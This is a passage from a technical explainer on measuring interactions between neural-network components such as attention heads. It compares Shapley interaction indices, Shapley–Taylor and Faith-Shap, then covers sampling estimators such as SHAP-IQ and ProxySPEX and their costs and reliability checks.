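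Both averages include only a fraction of the dividend of each set larger than a pair. If a set has r components, each pair inside it receives 1/(r − 1) of the set's dividend in the Shapley interaction index and 2/[r(r − 1)] in the Shapley–Taylor index. Since the set contains r(r − 1)/2 pairs, the Shapley–Taylor shares add up to one dividend, while the Shapley interaction shares add up to r/2 dividends, which is 1.5 for a set of three and 5 for a set of ten.

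### The axioms behind the two averages

Every measure so far satisfies pair versions of three Shapley axioms: additivity (here called linearity), symmetry and null player (here called dummy). Under the dummy axiom for pairs, a component that adds the same amount in every context has no interaction with any other. Any weighting that depends only on the size of the context satisfies all three axioms, so a further condition is needed to single out one index.

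The Shapley interaction index adds the recursion axiom, which requires the index for i and j to equal i's Shapley value when j is always intact minus i's Shapley value when j is always ablated. In the all-needed game, if B is always intact, A and C form a chain and A's value is 1/2. If B is always ablated, A's value is 0, so the index for A and B is +1/2. In the any-one game, A's value is 0 with B always intact and 1/2 with B always ablated, so the index is −1/2. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) recounts Grabisch and Roubens's proof that only one index satisfies recursion and the three shared axioms while matching the Shapley value for single components. The index is still used. For example, *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) estimates it for the nodes of molecular graphs.

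Dhamdhere and colleagues replace the recursion axiom with two others. One is efficiency, which requires the values for single components and pairs to sum to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley interaction index generally violates efficiency because the Shapley values of the single components already sum to that total, so the values for pairs would have to sum to zero.

The other is interaction distribution. Suppose a score is c when every member of some set is intact and 0 otherwise. In an analysis of order k, which covers sets of at most k components, smaller groups within that set must get 0 unless they have exactly k members. At order two, a single component therefore gets only v(i) − v(∅), and the pairs share the rest. In the all-needed game, the single components get 0 and the three pairs get 1/3 each. In the any-one game, the single components get 1 each and the pairs get −2/3 each. The values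 sum to 1 in both games.

Both indices extend to sets of any size. Let Δ_S(T) be the interaction term for a set S of s components in context T, computed like a dividend but with T intact throughout:

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(s − |R|) v(T with R), summed over all subsets R of S.

The Shapley interaction index of S is then

Σ [t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] Δ_S(T), summed over all contexts T.

The Shapley–Taylor index of order k has two cases:

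- if s < k, it is Δ_S(∅), the Harsanyi dividend;
- if s = k, it is Σ [k t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] Δ_S(T).

At k = 1, the Shapley–Taylor index is the ordinary Shapley value. It is named after the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. Here that point is the fully ablated network, and the terms for sets of size k correspond to the remainder.

A pair's Shapley–Taylor value therefore changes with the order of the analysis, even though the network stays the same. In the all-needed game, raising the order from two to three lowers each pair's value from 1/3 to 0 and gives the triple a value of 1. In the any-one game, the same change lowers each pair's value from −2/3 to −1 and gives the triple a value of +1. Readers need to know the order to interpret the Shapley–Taylor values a paper reports.

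### Is the Shapley interaction index wrong?

Dhamdhere and colleagues give two examples against the Shapley interaction index. In one, the score is the number of intact components out of three, plus a bonus c if all three are intact. The Shapley–Taylor index assigns each pair c/3, which adds up to the bonus. The Shapley interaction index assigns each pair c/2, a total of 1.5c. If we regain efficiency by subtracting half of each component's pair values from its Shapley value, the component is left with (1 + c/3) − c/2 = 1 − c/6. (They print 1 − c/3, but then the values don't add up to the total of 3 + c.) With a bonus of 12, each component gets −1, although each adds 1 when restored alone.

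The second example is a majority vote, in which the score is 1 if at least two of the three components are intact. The interaction term for A and B is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when C is ablated and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when C is intact. The results are:

| Measure for any pair | Majority game |
|---|---|
| Pairwise ablation matrix | −1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index (order two) | +1/3 |
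| Harsanyi dividend | +1 |

A and B are complementary without C (+1) and redundant with it (−1), so an average over the two contexts can be zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the zero a fault, since no component achieves anything alone, and they find it odd that the Shapley interaction index gives the triple −2. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids zero here only because it gives the empty context more weight. That is a poor reason to prefer it for a trained network, where the empty context is usually the least realistic one.

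### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues started from prediction instead. They look for one number per component and one per pair such that, for any subset S, adding up the numbers for the components and pairs inside S comes as close as possible to v(S). They fit these numbers by weighted least squares. The fit must be exact for the fully ablated and fully intact networks, and every other subset of size s has a weight proportional to

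(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. Fitting single components alone with these weights gives the Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues proved that, among indices defined by such a fit, only this one satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

At order two, the value for a pair is again a weighted average of the interaction term:

Σ [6 (t + 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)!] Δ(T).

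The contexts of size t have a total weight of 6(t + 1)(n − 1 − t) / [(n − 1)n(n + 1)], which is largest when about half of the other components are intact. The Banzhaf interaction index, a plain average over all contexts, concentrates its weight even more around these mid-sized contexts in a large network.

With three components, Faith-Shap gives pairs the same values as the Shapley interaction index, +1/2 in the all-needed game and −1/2 in the any-one game. Each single component gets −1/6 in the all-needed game and 5/6 in the any-one game, so the values in each game still sum to 1. Adding a component never lowers the score in the all-needed game, so −1/6 is best read as a regression coefficient, not as the effect of an ablation, but it does improve the predictions. In that game, Faith-Shap predicts −1/6 for one intact component and 1/6 for two, while order-two Shapley–Taylor predicts 0 and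 1/3. The true score is 0 in both cases, and the summed squared error over the six partly ablated networks is 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor.

Tsai and colleagues' main example has 11 people working on a task. The score is 0 with fewer than two people. With two or more, each person adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.1 because the two may not get along. The interaction term between two people is +1.9 when no one else is present, −1.1 with one other person present, and −0.1 with two or more others.

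| Measure | Value for any pair |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | +1.9 |
| Shapley–Taylor index (order two) | +0.1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 |
| Faith-Shap (order two) | −0.091 |
| Pairwise ablation matrix | −0.1 |

Here, the Shapley–Taylor index has the wrong sign as a measure of how two people get along in a working team. The same problem would arise in a network that produces nothing useful until enough of its components are intact. Faith-Shap is close to −0.1, and the ablation matrix gives exactly −0.1 from only four scores. However, the ablation matrix would be just as misleading if the odd behaviour occurred only in nearly complete teams.

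### Matching the index to the question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| If both components are removed from the working model, will the damage exceed the sum? | Pairwise ablation matrix |
| Which smallest sets of components produce the score, starting from nothing? | Harsanyi dividends of every order |
| How much would permanently removing one component change the other's Shapley value? | Shapley interaction index |
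| How can the whole score be divided among single components and pairs? | Shapley–Taylor index |
| What would the score be for a subset nobody has tested? | Faith-Shap |

The ablation matrix is the natural starting point for most work on trained networks because it describes a model that someone might use. The Shapley interaction index is a reasonable second measure because it can reveal backups that the matrix does not show. If the two measures have opposite signs for a pair of components, the pair's relationship changes with the context, and examining the terms at different context sizes is better than choosing between the indices.

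### What a single signed number leaves out

The majority game illustrates an objection that *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* raises against all such indices. A component's contribution can be unique (present whatever else is intact), redundant (available from other components too) or synergistic (present only in combination with other components). One signed number per pair mixes these together, so a zero can mean either that the components never interact or that opposite interactions cancel.

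The paper's formal argument uses the earlier three-bit odd-or-even model, a three-way exclusive-or. The score is now the model's average output (1 for odd, 0 for even) for one particular input. That average is 1/2 unless all three bits are intact, so every dividend is zero except the triple's, which is +1/2 on half of the inputs and −1/2 on the other half. According to the theorem, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap give every pair zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair a value of magnitude 1/4.

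The pairs' Shapley–Taylor values are zero only at order three, where each pair receives just its own dividend, which is zero. The triple receives the full ±1/2, so the analysis still reports the interaction, although the paper describes the zeros as erasing it. At order two there is no entry for the triple, so each pair receives a third of the triple's dividend, with magnitude 1/6. Faith-Shap at order two gives each pair a magnitude of 1/4, the same as the Shapley interaction index. The changing signs depend on the choice of score. If the score is the negative of the squared error, the triple's dividend is +1/2 on every input, and all the order-two pair values are positive.

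The paper also reports that, in small networks trained on this task, its own measures recover about 411 times as much signal as the Shapley interaction index. By its theorem, the ratio should be about 2 on any one input (1/2 against 1/4). A ratio in the hundreds could arise if the comparison averaged the signed values over inputs, where +1/4 and −1/4 cancel. The objection doesn't depend on this experiment, because in the majority game an average already hides two opposite interactions.

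### Minimum and maximum over contexts

The paper's alternative is to report extremes. For each component, it compares three numbers: the contribution when all the other components under study are ablated (the contribution alone), the smallest contribution in any context, and the largest. It then defines

- unique = smallest,
- redundant = alone − smallest,
- synergistic = largest − alone.

The three parts add up to the largest contribution. A member of the backup pair contributes 1 alone and 0 when its partner is intact, so its contribution is entirely redundant. A member of the chain contributes 0 alone and 1 when its partner is intact, so its contribution is entirely synergistic.

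This works less well in the majority game, where a component contributes 0 alone, 1 with one other component intact, and 0 with both others intact. The redundant part is 0 − 0 = 0, even though the intact network can lose any one component without damage. The formula misses this redundancy because it only counts a loss relative to what the component contributes alone.

The paper's separate measure for pairs avoids this problem. A pair's synergy is the largest positive interaction term in any context, and its redundancy is the size of the largest negative one. In the majority game both are 1, which correctly shows that the pair's relationship changes with context.

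The main test is the one on all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. It used mean ablation and the logit difference averaged over 30 prompts, with five sets of prompts. The other heads stayed intact. Some of the results were:

| Head | Class | Alone | Unique (smallest) | Redundant | Synergistic | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.191 |
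| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | 0.783 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | 1.815 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 | 1.508 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 | 0.441 |

Heads 8.6 and 5.5 contribute something in every context and several times as much in the best one, as expected of heads in a chain. Induction and S-inhibition heads also show the clearest pairwise result, with average synergy of 0.383 and average redundancy of 0.003.

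Head 9.6 is harder to interpret. Its redundant part, as defined, is 1.368, the largest of the ten heads. But if other heads merely took over its job, its contribution would fall only from 0.153 to zero. The remaining 1.214 is harm, because restoring head 9.6 lowers the logit difference by that much in at least one context. The paper attributes the negative value to a backup role, although Wang and colleagues list 9.6 as an ordinary name mover. The definition therefore counts harm as redundancy, just as the negative interaction term for exclusive-or also covered interference.

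According to the paper, activation patching of one head at a time barely detects heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11. However, its single-head score comes from restoring one head while the other nine are ablated. The more common experiment is to ablate one head in the intact model, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.451 for head 4.11 that way. Whether a single-head test detects head 4.11 therefore depends on whether the other nine heads are ablated or intact.

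Some of the paper's conclusions also conflict with its own numbers. Its appendix describes pairs within the name-mover and S-inhibition classes as mainly redundant, but average synergy is higher than average redundancy in both classes. The difference is clearer for S-inhibition heads, with average synergy of 0.200 and average redundancy of 0.039.

A second analysis covered 26 heads, which have about 67 million combinations, so it presumably relied on a sample. Synergy exceeded redundancy in 204 of the 325 pairs. The sample seems to have missed important contexts. The larger test includes every context from the ten-head test, with the extra 16 heads intact, so the true extremes can only stay the same or move further apart. But average synergy among the same six S-inhibition pairs fell from 0.200 to 0.148, and head 9.6's smallest contribution rose from −1.214 to −1.061. Different prompts might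 explain part of these changes.

Even when a researcher can test every context, extremes tend to be overestimates, like the largest entries in a noisy ablation matrix. With ten heads, the extreme for each pair is selected from 256 contexts. An extreme also doesn't show whether the interaction occurs in one context or in a hundred.

### Are sparse dividends a network's real concepts?

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that a well-trained network has only a few sizeable Harsanyi dividends on any given input, and that these are the basic patterns it uses for inference. Their evidence concerns input variables such as words and image patches, not heads or neurons.

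Three language models were tested on 1,000 sentences. Ten words were chosen in each sentence and every combination of them was masked, which gives 1,024 sets of words per sentence. On average, only about 29 sets in OPT-1.3B, 30 in Aquila-7B and 51 in LLaMA-7B had a Harsanyi dividend larger than 5% of the strongest one. Adding up these few dividends should approximately reproduce the model's output on all the masked versions of the sentence.

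They also prove an upper bound on the number of sizeable dividends under three conditions:

1. Dividends above some order are zero.
2. The average score never falls as more words are left unmasked.
3. The average score doesn't collapse under masking. With m′ words intact it must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m words intact, for some constant p.

In the experiments, p was about 0.9 to 1.5, and the second condition held for 85% to 90% of sentences. The first condition was weak in practice because the experiments used ten words and allowed orders up to nine, which excluded only the dividend of all ten together. The resulting bounds averaged about 184 to 293 sets, several times the number observed.

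These results support sparsity, but sparse dividends need not be concepts. Dividends reproduce the scores of any function, even a random one, so only their sparsity, not the exact match, is evidence about how a network works. That sparsity depends on building dividends up from the empty set. For example, an OR relationship among ten variables, which holds when at least one is present, has 1,023 non-zero dividends, all of magnitude 1. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this case, giving the example of a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches, and suggest treating such a relationship as a single concept and removing it first. They also list parity tasks as an exception.

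Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, argue in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that sparsity alone doesn't make an interaction a faithful description of the network. To handle cases where any one of several variables is enough to produce an effect, they split the output into two parts. They explain one part with ordinary dividends ("AND" interactions) and the other with "OR" interactions, which are calculated by removing variables from the intact input. For a pair, the OR interaction is the negative of the ablation-matrix entry for that part of the output.

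The split into AND and OR interactions isn't unique. Chen and colleagues give a small logical function that can be described exactly with either three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or six AND interactions. When they searched for the sparsest split of one BERT model's output on one sentence, two runs with different starting values shared only 21% of their top 100 interactions. The scores determine plain Harsanyi dividends uniquely, but representing an OR relationship with them takes several AND interactions.

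Noise is a problem for both kinds. If each score has independent noise with variance σ², a dividend of order m has variance 2^m σ², because it combines 2^m scores. The standard deviation is 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a set of ten, so a large high-order dividend may be entirely noise.

To remedy this, Chen and colleagues jointly analyse two models trained for the same task and favour interactions that appear in both. This increased the overlap between models, and low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones. However, some increase was to be expected because the method favours shared interactions.

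Network components probably don't have equally sparse dividends. Ghorbani and Zou found that Inception-v3 breaks after losing about 10% of its filters at random. If the broken network keeps 1% of the score, the third condition requires p to be at least 44, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Backups also add many non-zero dividends. The IOI circuit has eight heads labelled as backups, and if any one of eight heads were enough for a task, the game would have 255 non-zero dividends.

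## What the estimates cost and how to sample

Scoring every subset of the components makes it possible to compute every index in the previous section exactly, but each extra component doubles the number of subsets and so the time needed. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* tested all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads in about 21 minutes on one CPU. At that speed, 15 heads would take 11 hours, 20 heads would take 15 days, and the full 26-head circuit, with about 67 million subsets, would take 2.6 years. Enough GPUs could score all the subsets of the 26 heads, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, which no computer could score.

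The pairwise ablation matrix avoids this problem by using one context per pair. Any measure that averages over contexts has to sample them.

### How many contexts one estimate needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe answer. If every draw lies in a range of width B, the average of K independent draws misses the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2Kε²/B²). Setting that probability to δ and solving for K gives

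K = B² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1 and we want an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. One contribution, v(T with i) − v(T), lies between −1 and 1, so B = 2 and K = 4 × 3.689 / 0.005, or about 2,950 contexts. An interaction term lies between −2 and 2, a range twice as wide, so it needs four times as many contexts, about 11,800. If we count scoring one subset on the prompts as one run, each contribution takes two runs and each interaction term takes four.

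| Error allowed | Contexts for a Shapley value | Runs | Contexts for an average interaction term | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,952 | 5,904 | 11,805 | 47,220 |
| 0.01 | 73,778 | 147,556 | 295,111 | 1,180,444 |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of components, which makes sampling possible for large networks, but the number still matters indirectly. The Shapley values of 144 heads sum to at most 1 on this scale, so they average at most 0.007, and an error of 0.05 would be much larger than most of them. The number of contexts needed per estimate also grows, but slowly, with the number of estimates that must be accurate at once. For the estimates of all 10,296 pairs of heads to be within 0.05 together, each pair needs about 3.5 times as many contexts as a pair estimated alone.

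In practice, estimates usually need far fewer draws. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every draw lands at one end of the range or the other, but most components do little in most contexts. If an interaction term has a standard deviation of 0.2 across contexts, the normal approximation gives (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.05)², or about 62 contexts instead of 11,800. A pilot sample can estimate the standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the logit difference, which has no fixed limits, so the practical choice there is an interval based on the observed variance.

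### A second source of noise

The score itself is an average over prompts, and more contexts don't remove the error that comes from having few prompts. If a researcher tests K contexts on the same m prompts, the variance of the estimate is

A/K + C/m + D/(Km),

where A is the variance between contexts, C the variance between prompts, and D what is left over. With 100 contexts and 100 prompts, and A, C and D all equal to 0.04, the standard error is 0.028. Spending the same 10,000 combinations on 10,000 contexts, each with its own fresh prompt, brings it down to 0.0035. The scores that make up one term should still share a prompt. The Hoeffding counts above then cover both sources of noise, since a contribution on a single prompt also lies between −1 and 1.

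A fixed set of prompts is still better for seeing how a pair's term changes between contexts, because one prompt per context would mix variation between prompts with variation between contexts. A small fixed set can also be good enough. In the test on ten IOI heads, contexts were not sampled, so any spread between the five sets of prompts came from the prompts alone. With only 30 prompts per set, the standard deviation was at most 0.03 for nearly all of the heads' measures.

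### Sampling orderings

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. Each score is used for two components, since it is measured after one is restored and before the next. For 144 heads, 2,952 orderings take about 422,000 runs, half as many as sampling contexts separately for each head.

The method is much less efficient for the Shapley interaction index. That index treats the two members of a pair as a single item in the ordering, so an ordering provides terms only for pairs whose members are next to each other. With 144 heads, that is 143 of the 10,296 pairs. Giving every pair 11,805 terms would take about 850,000 orderings and 243 million runs. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach very inefficient for that reason. For the Shapley–Taylor index, every ordering provides a term for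 every pair, but most of those terms need an extra run, so one ordering of 144 heads takes about 10,440 runs.

### Early stopping and bandits

Ghorbani and Zou sped up permutation sampling in two ways to make it practical for image networks with thousands of filters. One is the shortcut described earlier, which skips contributions in badly damaged networks. They go through each ordering backwards, removing filters from the intact network, and stop once the score drops below a threshold. This cuts computation by nearly a factor of ten.

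Early stopping is safe only if the score stays low after the stopping point. On IOI, ablating the 26-head circuit lowers the score more than ablating all 144 heads, so the score partly recovers as the remaining heads are ablated. Early stopping would miss that recovery and the negative contributions that cause it.

The other change is to stop sampling filters whose rank is already clear. This treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing which slot machines to keep playing. The algorithm keeps a running average and a confidence interval for each filter's value. To find the top 100 filters, it takes the value currently in 100th place and continues sampling only the filters whose intervals contain that value. It stops when there is no doubt about which filters belong in the top 100.

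On SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for plain permutation sampling. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. Using fewer samples leaves only rough values for components far from the cut-off, which is acceptable in a search for the most important filters. The method is less suited to finding interactions, because two components that combine like an exclusive-or each have a Shapley value of zero and would be among the first to be dropped.

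### Using every run for every pair

Permutation sampling wastes runs because it only uses a score as part of a particular difference. SHAP-IQ instead writes the index as a weighted sum of the scores themselves. For the Shapley interaction index, let m(t) = t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!, the weight of a context of size t. A subset S with s components then has, for the pair i and j, the weight

- m(s − 2) if it contains both,
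- −m(s − 1) if it contains one,
- m(s) if it contains neither.

Any subset falls under one of these cases for any pair, so one run updates every pair at once. With three components all the weights are +1/2 or −1/2. In the any-one game, where a single intact component is enough for a score of 1, they work out like this:

| Intact | Score | Weight for A and B | Weight for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
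| None | 0 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| A | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| B | 1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| C | 1 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| A, B | 1 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| A, C | 1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| B, C | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| A, B, C | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| Weighted sum | | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Both sums match the value of −1/2 found earlier. With more components, SHAP-IQ scores all of the very small and very large subsets, since there are few of them, and samples the rest. It divides each sampled term by the probability of drawing that subset, which makes the estimate correct on average. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this and show that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The method's weakness is that it adds and subtracts whole scores, which cancel only on average. If most subsets score around 0.9 and the interactions are around 0.01, it takes a large sample for the 0.9s to cancel.

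*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces that noise by sorting the sampled subsets into groups, called strata, within which scores should vary less than they do overall. For each pair, the method keeps a separate average for every combination of subset size and which of the two members are intact, then combines the averages. For an image cut into 16 patches, 5,000 of the 65,536 possible runs gave values almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, while permutation sampling with the same number of runs was visibly wrong. Only the final weights depend on the choice of index, so the researcher can choose it after sampling and use the same runs to compare the Shapley interaction index with Shapley–Taylor. But the number of strata grows with the network. With 144 heads, each pair has 572 strata, so 5,000 runs would leave fewer than nine per stratum on average.

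KernelSHAP-IQ estimates interaction indices by regression. Fitting an additive model to the scores by weighted least squares gives the Shapley values, and *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting a second model to the residuals gives the pairwise Shapley interaction index. In the second fit, each pair contributes minus half its index to the prediction for subsets that contain exactly one of its members, and nothing for other subsets. For example, each component of the backup pair has a Shapley value of 1/2, so the additive model predicts 1/2 when only one is intact, but the true score is 1. The residual of 1/2 is minus half the pair's index of −1.

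The proof covers pairs. For larger sets there are only conjectures, which held up in numerical checks. The regression for 144 heads has 10,296 unknown pair values, so it needs at least that many runs unless the researcher adds an assumption, such as that most of the values are zero. In Kolpaczki and colleagues' tests, a regression method also beat SVARM-IQ at estimating Faith-Shap, the only index both could estimate. All these comparisons used inputs such as words and image patches, with at most 16 inputs in the SVARM-IQ tests, so how the methods rank on attention heads is unknown.

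### Sharing draws within a pair

For a few chosen pairs, the four-score formula is better. Diamond sampling uses the same context and the same random replacement values for all four scores. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* found that this sharing cut the variance by a factor of 3.58 on a synthetic dataset. On the three-bit exclusive-or, it increased the variance by about 16%, because the scores of neighbouring subsets there are no more alike than those of subsets that differ in both components.

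Sharing helped for all 45 pairs of the ten IOI heads, by a median factor of 886. The whole gain came from using one context for all four scores, because mean ablation has no random replacement values to share. The comparison method drew a different context for each score, but anyone who computes the interaction term from its definition already uses the same context for all four.

The factor still helps in choosing between methods. Suppose a researcher has R runs and m pairs. Computing four scores per context gives each pair R/(4m) terms. Reusing every run gives each pair R/4 scores of each of the four kinds, but from unrelated contexts. Reuse is better only if m is larger than the factor by which unrelated contexts increase the variance. If that factor were 886 throughout GPT-2 small, the four-score method would be better for the 325 pairs of the IOI circuit, and reuse would be better for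 all 10,296 pairs in the model. Sorting by size, as SVARM-IQ does, should lower the number of pairs above which reuse is better.

### Sparse recovery with SPEX and ProxySPEX

The methods so far assume nothing about which interactions exist. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) and its successor ProxySPEX assume that only a few matter and that those few involve a small number of components. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, write the scores in terms of Fourier coefficients, one for each set of components T:

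F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), summed over all subsets S.

The Banzhaf interaction index for a pair is the unweighted average of its interaction term over all contexts, and it equals four times the pair's coefficient. If nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, a modest number of well-chosen runs can identify the few large ones, much as an error-correcting code can locate a few wrong bits without checking each one. With 100 components, SPEX needs around 20,000 runs to search the roughly 79 million sets of up to five members.

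ProxySPEX adds a third assumption, hierarchy: when a set has a large coefficient, the sets made by leaving out one member usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Among the largest coefficients, more than 80% of these smaller sets were also on the list. The method has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets, with each component equally likely to be intact or ablated, and score them.
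2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and they learn hierarchical patterns easily.
3. Work out the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which needs no further runs of the network.
4. Keep the largest coefficients (about 200 were enough in their tests) and, if it helps, re-estimate them by regression.

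This method matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only three to five times faster, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

Chains, where all k components are necessary, and backups, where any one is enough, both satisfy the hierarchy assumption, because every non-empty set of components has a coefficient of the same size, 1/2ᵏ. An exclusive-or violates it, because the full set is the only non-empty set with a nonzero coefficient. The trees did poorly in a simulation with ten five-member interactions and no lower-order terms.

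Random sampling rarely ablates every member of a large group of backups at once. For eight interchangeable heads, this happens in only one subset out of 256, or about 20 times in a sample of 5,000, and their effect is spread over 255 tiny coefficients. A researcher who suspects such a group should ablate the whole group directly.

### ProxySPEX on the heads of Llama

Butler and colleagues applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They used 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from the MMLU benchmark and studied three blocks of 96 heads separately (layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32). For each block, they zeroed 5,000 random subsets of its heads, left all other layers intact, and measured accuracy on 120 of the questions. Each run took about 1.7 seconds on an H100 GPU, so each block took around two and a half hours.

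They then used the results to prune heads. They fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO, an additive regression that sets small effects to zero, to the same 5,000 scores. Each model picked the set of heads it predicted to be best for a given number kept, and the researchers tested the pruned network on the remaining 111 questions. A third method took the best of 5,000 random sets of the right size. ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than both alternatives in all three blocks and at all three pruning levels. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later account, reports that pruning this way can raise accuracy above that of the full model.

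Because LASSO used the same data, the difference is good evidence that interactions matter for choosing which heads to keep. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the test covered only one subject in one model, and with 111 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a 95% interval of about nine points either way.

The fitted coefficients also show how much of the variation in accuracy comes from interactions. Butler and colleagues squared the coefficients and divided the total among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Single heads accounted for most of the total in the first three layers. The share from interactions grew with depth, and in the later layers they attribute most of the total to interactions between heads in the same layer. Only about a third of the possible pairs in a block are in the same layer, so the number of pairs alone doesn't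 explain this.

Heads in the same layer can't form a chain, because none receives another's output. Their interactions must arise in later processing or in the score. Scoring by accuracy probably contributes, since an answer flips from wrong to right at a threshold even if the heads' effects on the logits are additive.

The ablation method may contribute as well. After zeroing some heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, doubling it if half the heads were gone. Suppose one head in a 32-head layer contributes u and the rest contribute nothing. With 16 heads intact, including the active one, its scaled contribution is 2u, and ablating one of the idle heads raises that to 2.13u. The idle head then has an interaction term of −0.13u with the active one, even though it contributes nothing. Each term is small, but the scaling affects every pair in the layer.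 The scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase in later layers. Repeating the experiment without scaling, and with a logit score, would show how much of the pattern remains.

### Fitting a model shaped like the network

An estimator can also use knowledge of which components are likely to interact. TN-SHAP-G (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026), which explains predictions about molecules, fits a compact model of the scores with the same shape as the molecule, so that distant atoms can interact only through the atoms between them. It computes Shapley values and pair interactions from the fitted model with no further runs. With as few as 50 runs, it produced Shapley values that had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones, and it used 10 to 100 times fewer runs than SHAP-IQ.

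Attention heads have less usable structure, because they all share the residual stream, which makes any two heads in different layers direct neighbours. A sparse map of the connections in a known circuit might work instead, but a fitted model with the same structure would tend to miss interactions that the map leaves out.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Approximate runs |
|---|---|---|
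| Up to about 15 components | Score every subset | Up to 32,768 |
| A few chosen pairs, in a network of any size | Four scores per sampled context, sharing prompts and replacement values | 4 per context for each pair |
| All pairs among about 15 to 100 components | SVARM-IQ or KernelSHAP-IQ | Several times the number of pairs |
| About 100 to 1,000 components, with few strong interactions expected | ProxySPEX | 5,000 for 96 components, 82,000 for 1,024 |
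| Thousands of components, when only the top ones matter | Permutation sampling with early stopping and a bandit | Up to about 10,000 samples for most components |

The ProxySPEX figures assume 8n log₂ n runs, a rule of thumb that Butler and colleagues used for their largest budgets on inputs. At 1.7 seconds per run, analyzing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 39 hours. The boundaries between the rows are rough, and a slow model or a long prompt set lowers them.

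### When not to trust an estimate

The easiest check is to repeat the whole estimate with a different random seed and see which pairs change sign. Changing the contexts and the prompts separately shows which of the two needs a larger sample. But agreement across a few seeds is weak evidence that a pair interacts. The estimate for a pair with no interaction has the same sign in five independent repeats one time in 16, so among 10,296 such pairs about 640 would look stable.

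Shapley values should sum to v(N) − v(∅), and a clear mismatch means that something is wrong. A match is informative only if the estimator doesn't guarantee it. Permutation sampling does, because the contributions in each ordering add up to that total. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that SHAP-IQ also preserves the sum, and KernelSHAP imposes it as a constraint. The check is informative when contexts are sampled separately for each component, and for SVARM-IQ and the bandit method, which gives components different numbers of samples. Even then, the tolerance has to allow for the error in the sum, which is about ±0.6 if 144 values each have an independent error of ±0.05.

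The most demanding check is to predict the scores of subsets not used in the fit. Butler and colleagues measure this with R², the share of the variance in those scores that the estimates explain. A high R² is little evidence about interactions unless it is compared with the R² of an additive model. If the additive model explains 95% of the variance and adding pairs raises that to 96%, both models predict well, but the pairs explain at most a fifth of the variance that the additive model leaves unexplained.

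The held-out subsets should also resemble the ablations the researcher wants to predict. An estimate can be accurate for networks with half their heads missing and still be wrong about a nearly intact one. If the goal is to predict the effect of removing two or three heads from a working model, the researcher should hold out ablations of two or three heads and compare the predicted damage with the measured damage.

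## How large interactions have been in trained networks

An interaction term of −0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is in logits or accuracy and whether the single effects are closer to 0.1 or 10. Dividing the joint damage by the sum of the single effects makes studies easier to compare. The ratio is 1 when effects add, below 1 when components are complementary and above 1 when they are redundant. In the IOI circuit, it is 0.78 for heads 5.5 and 8.6, and 1.9 for the name movers together with their backups.

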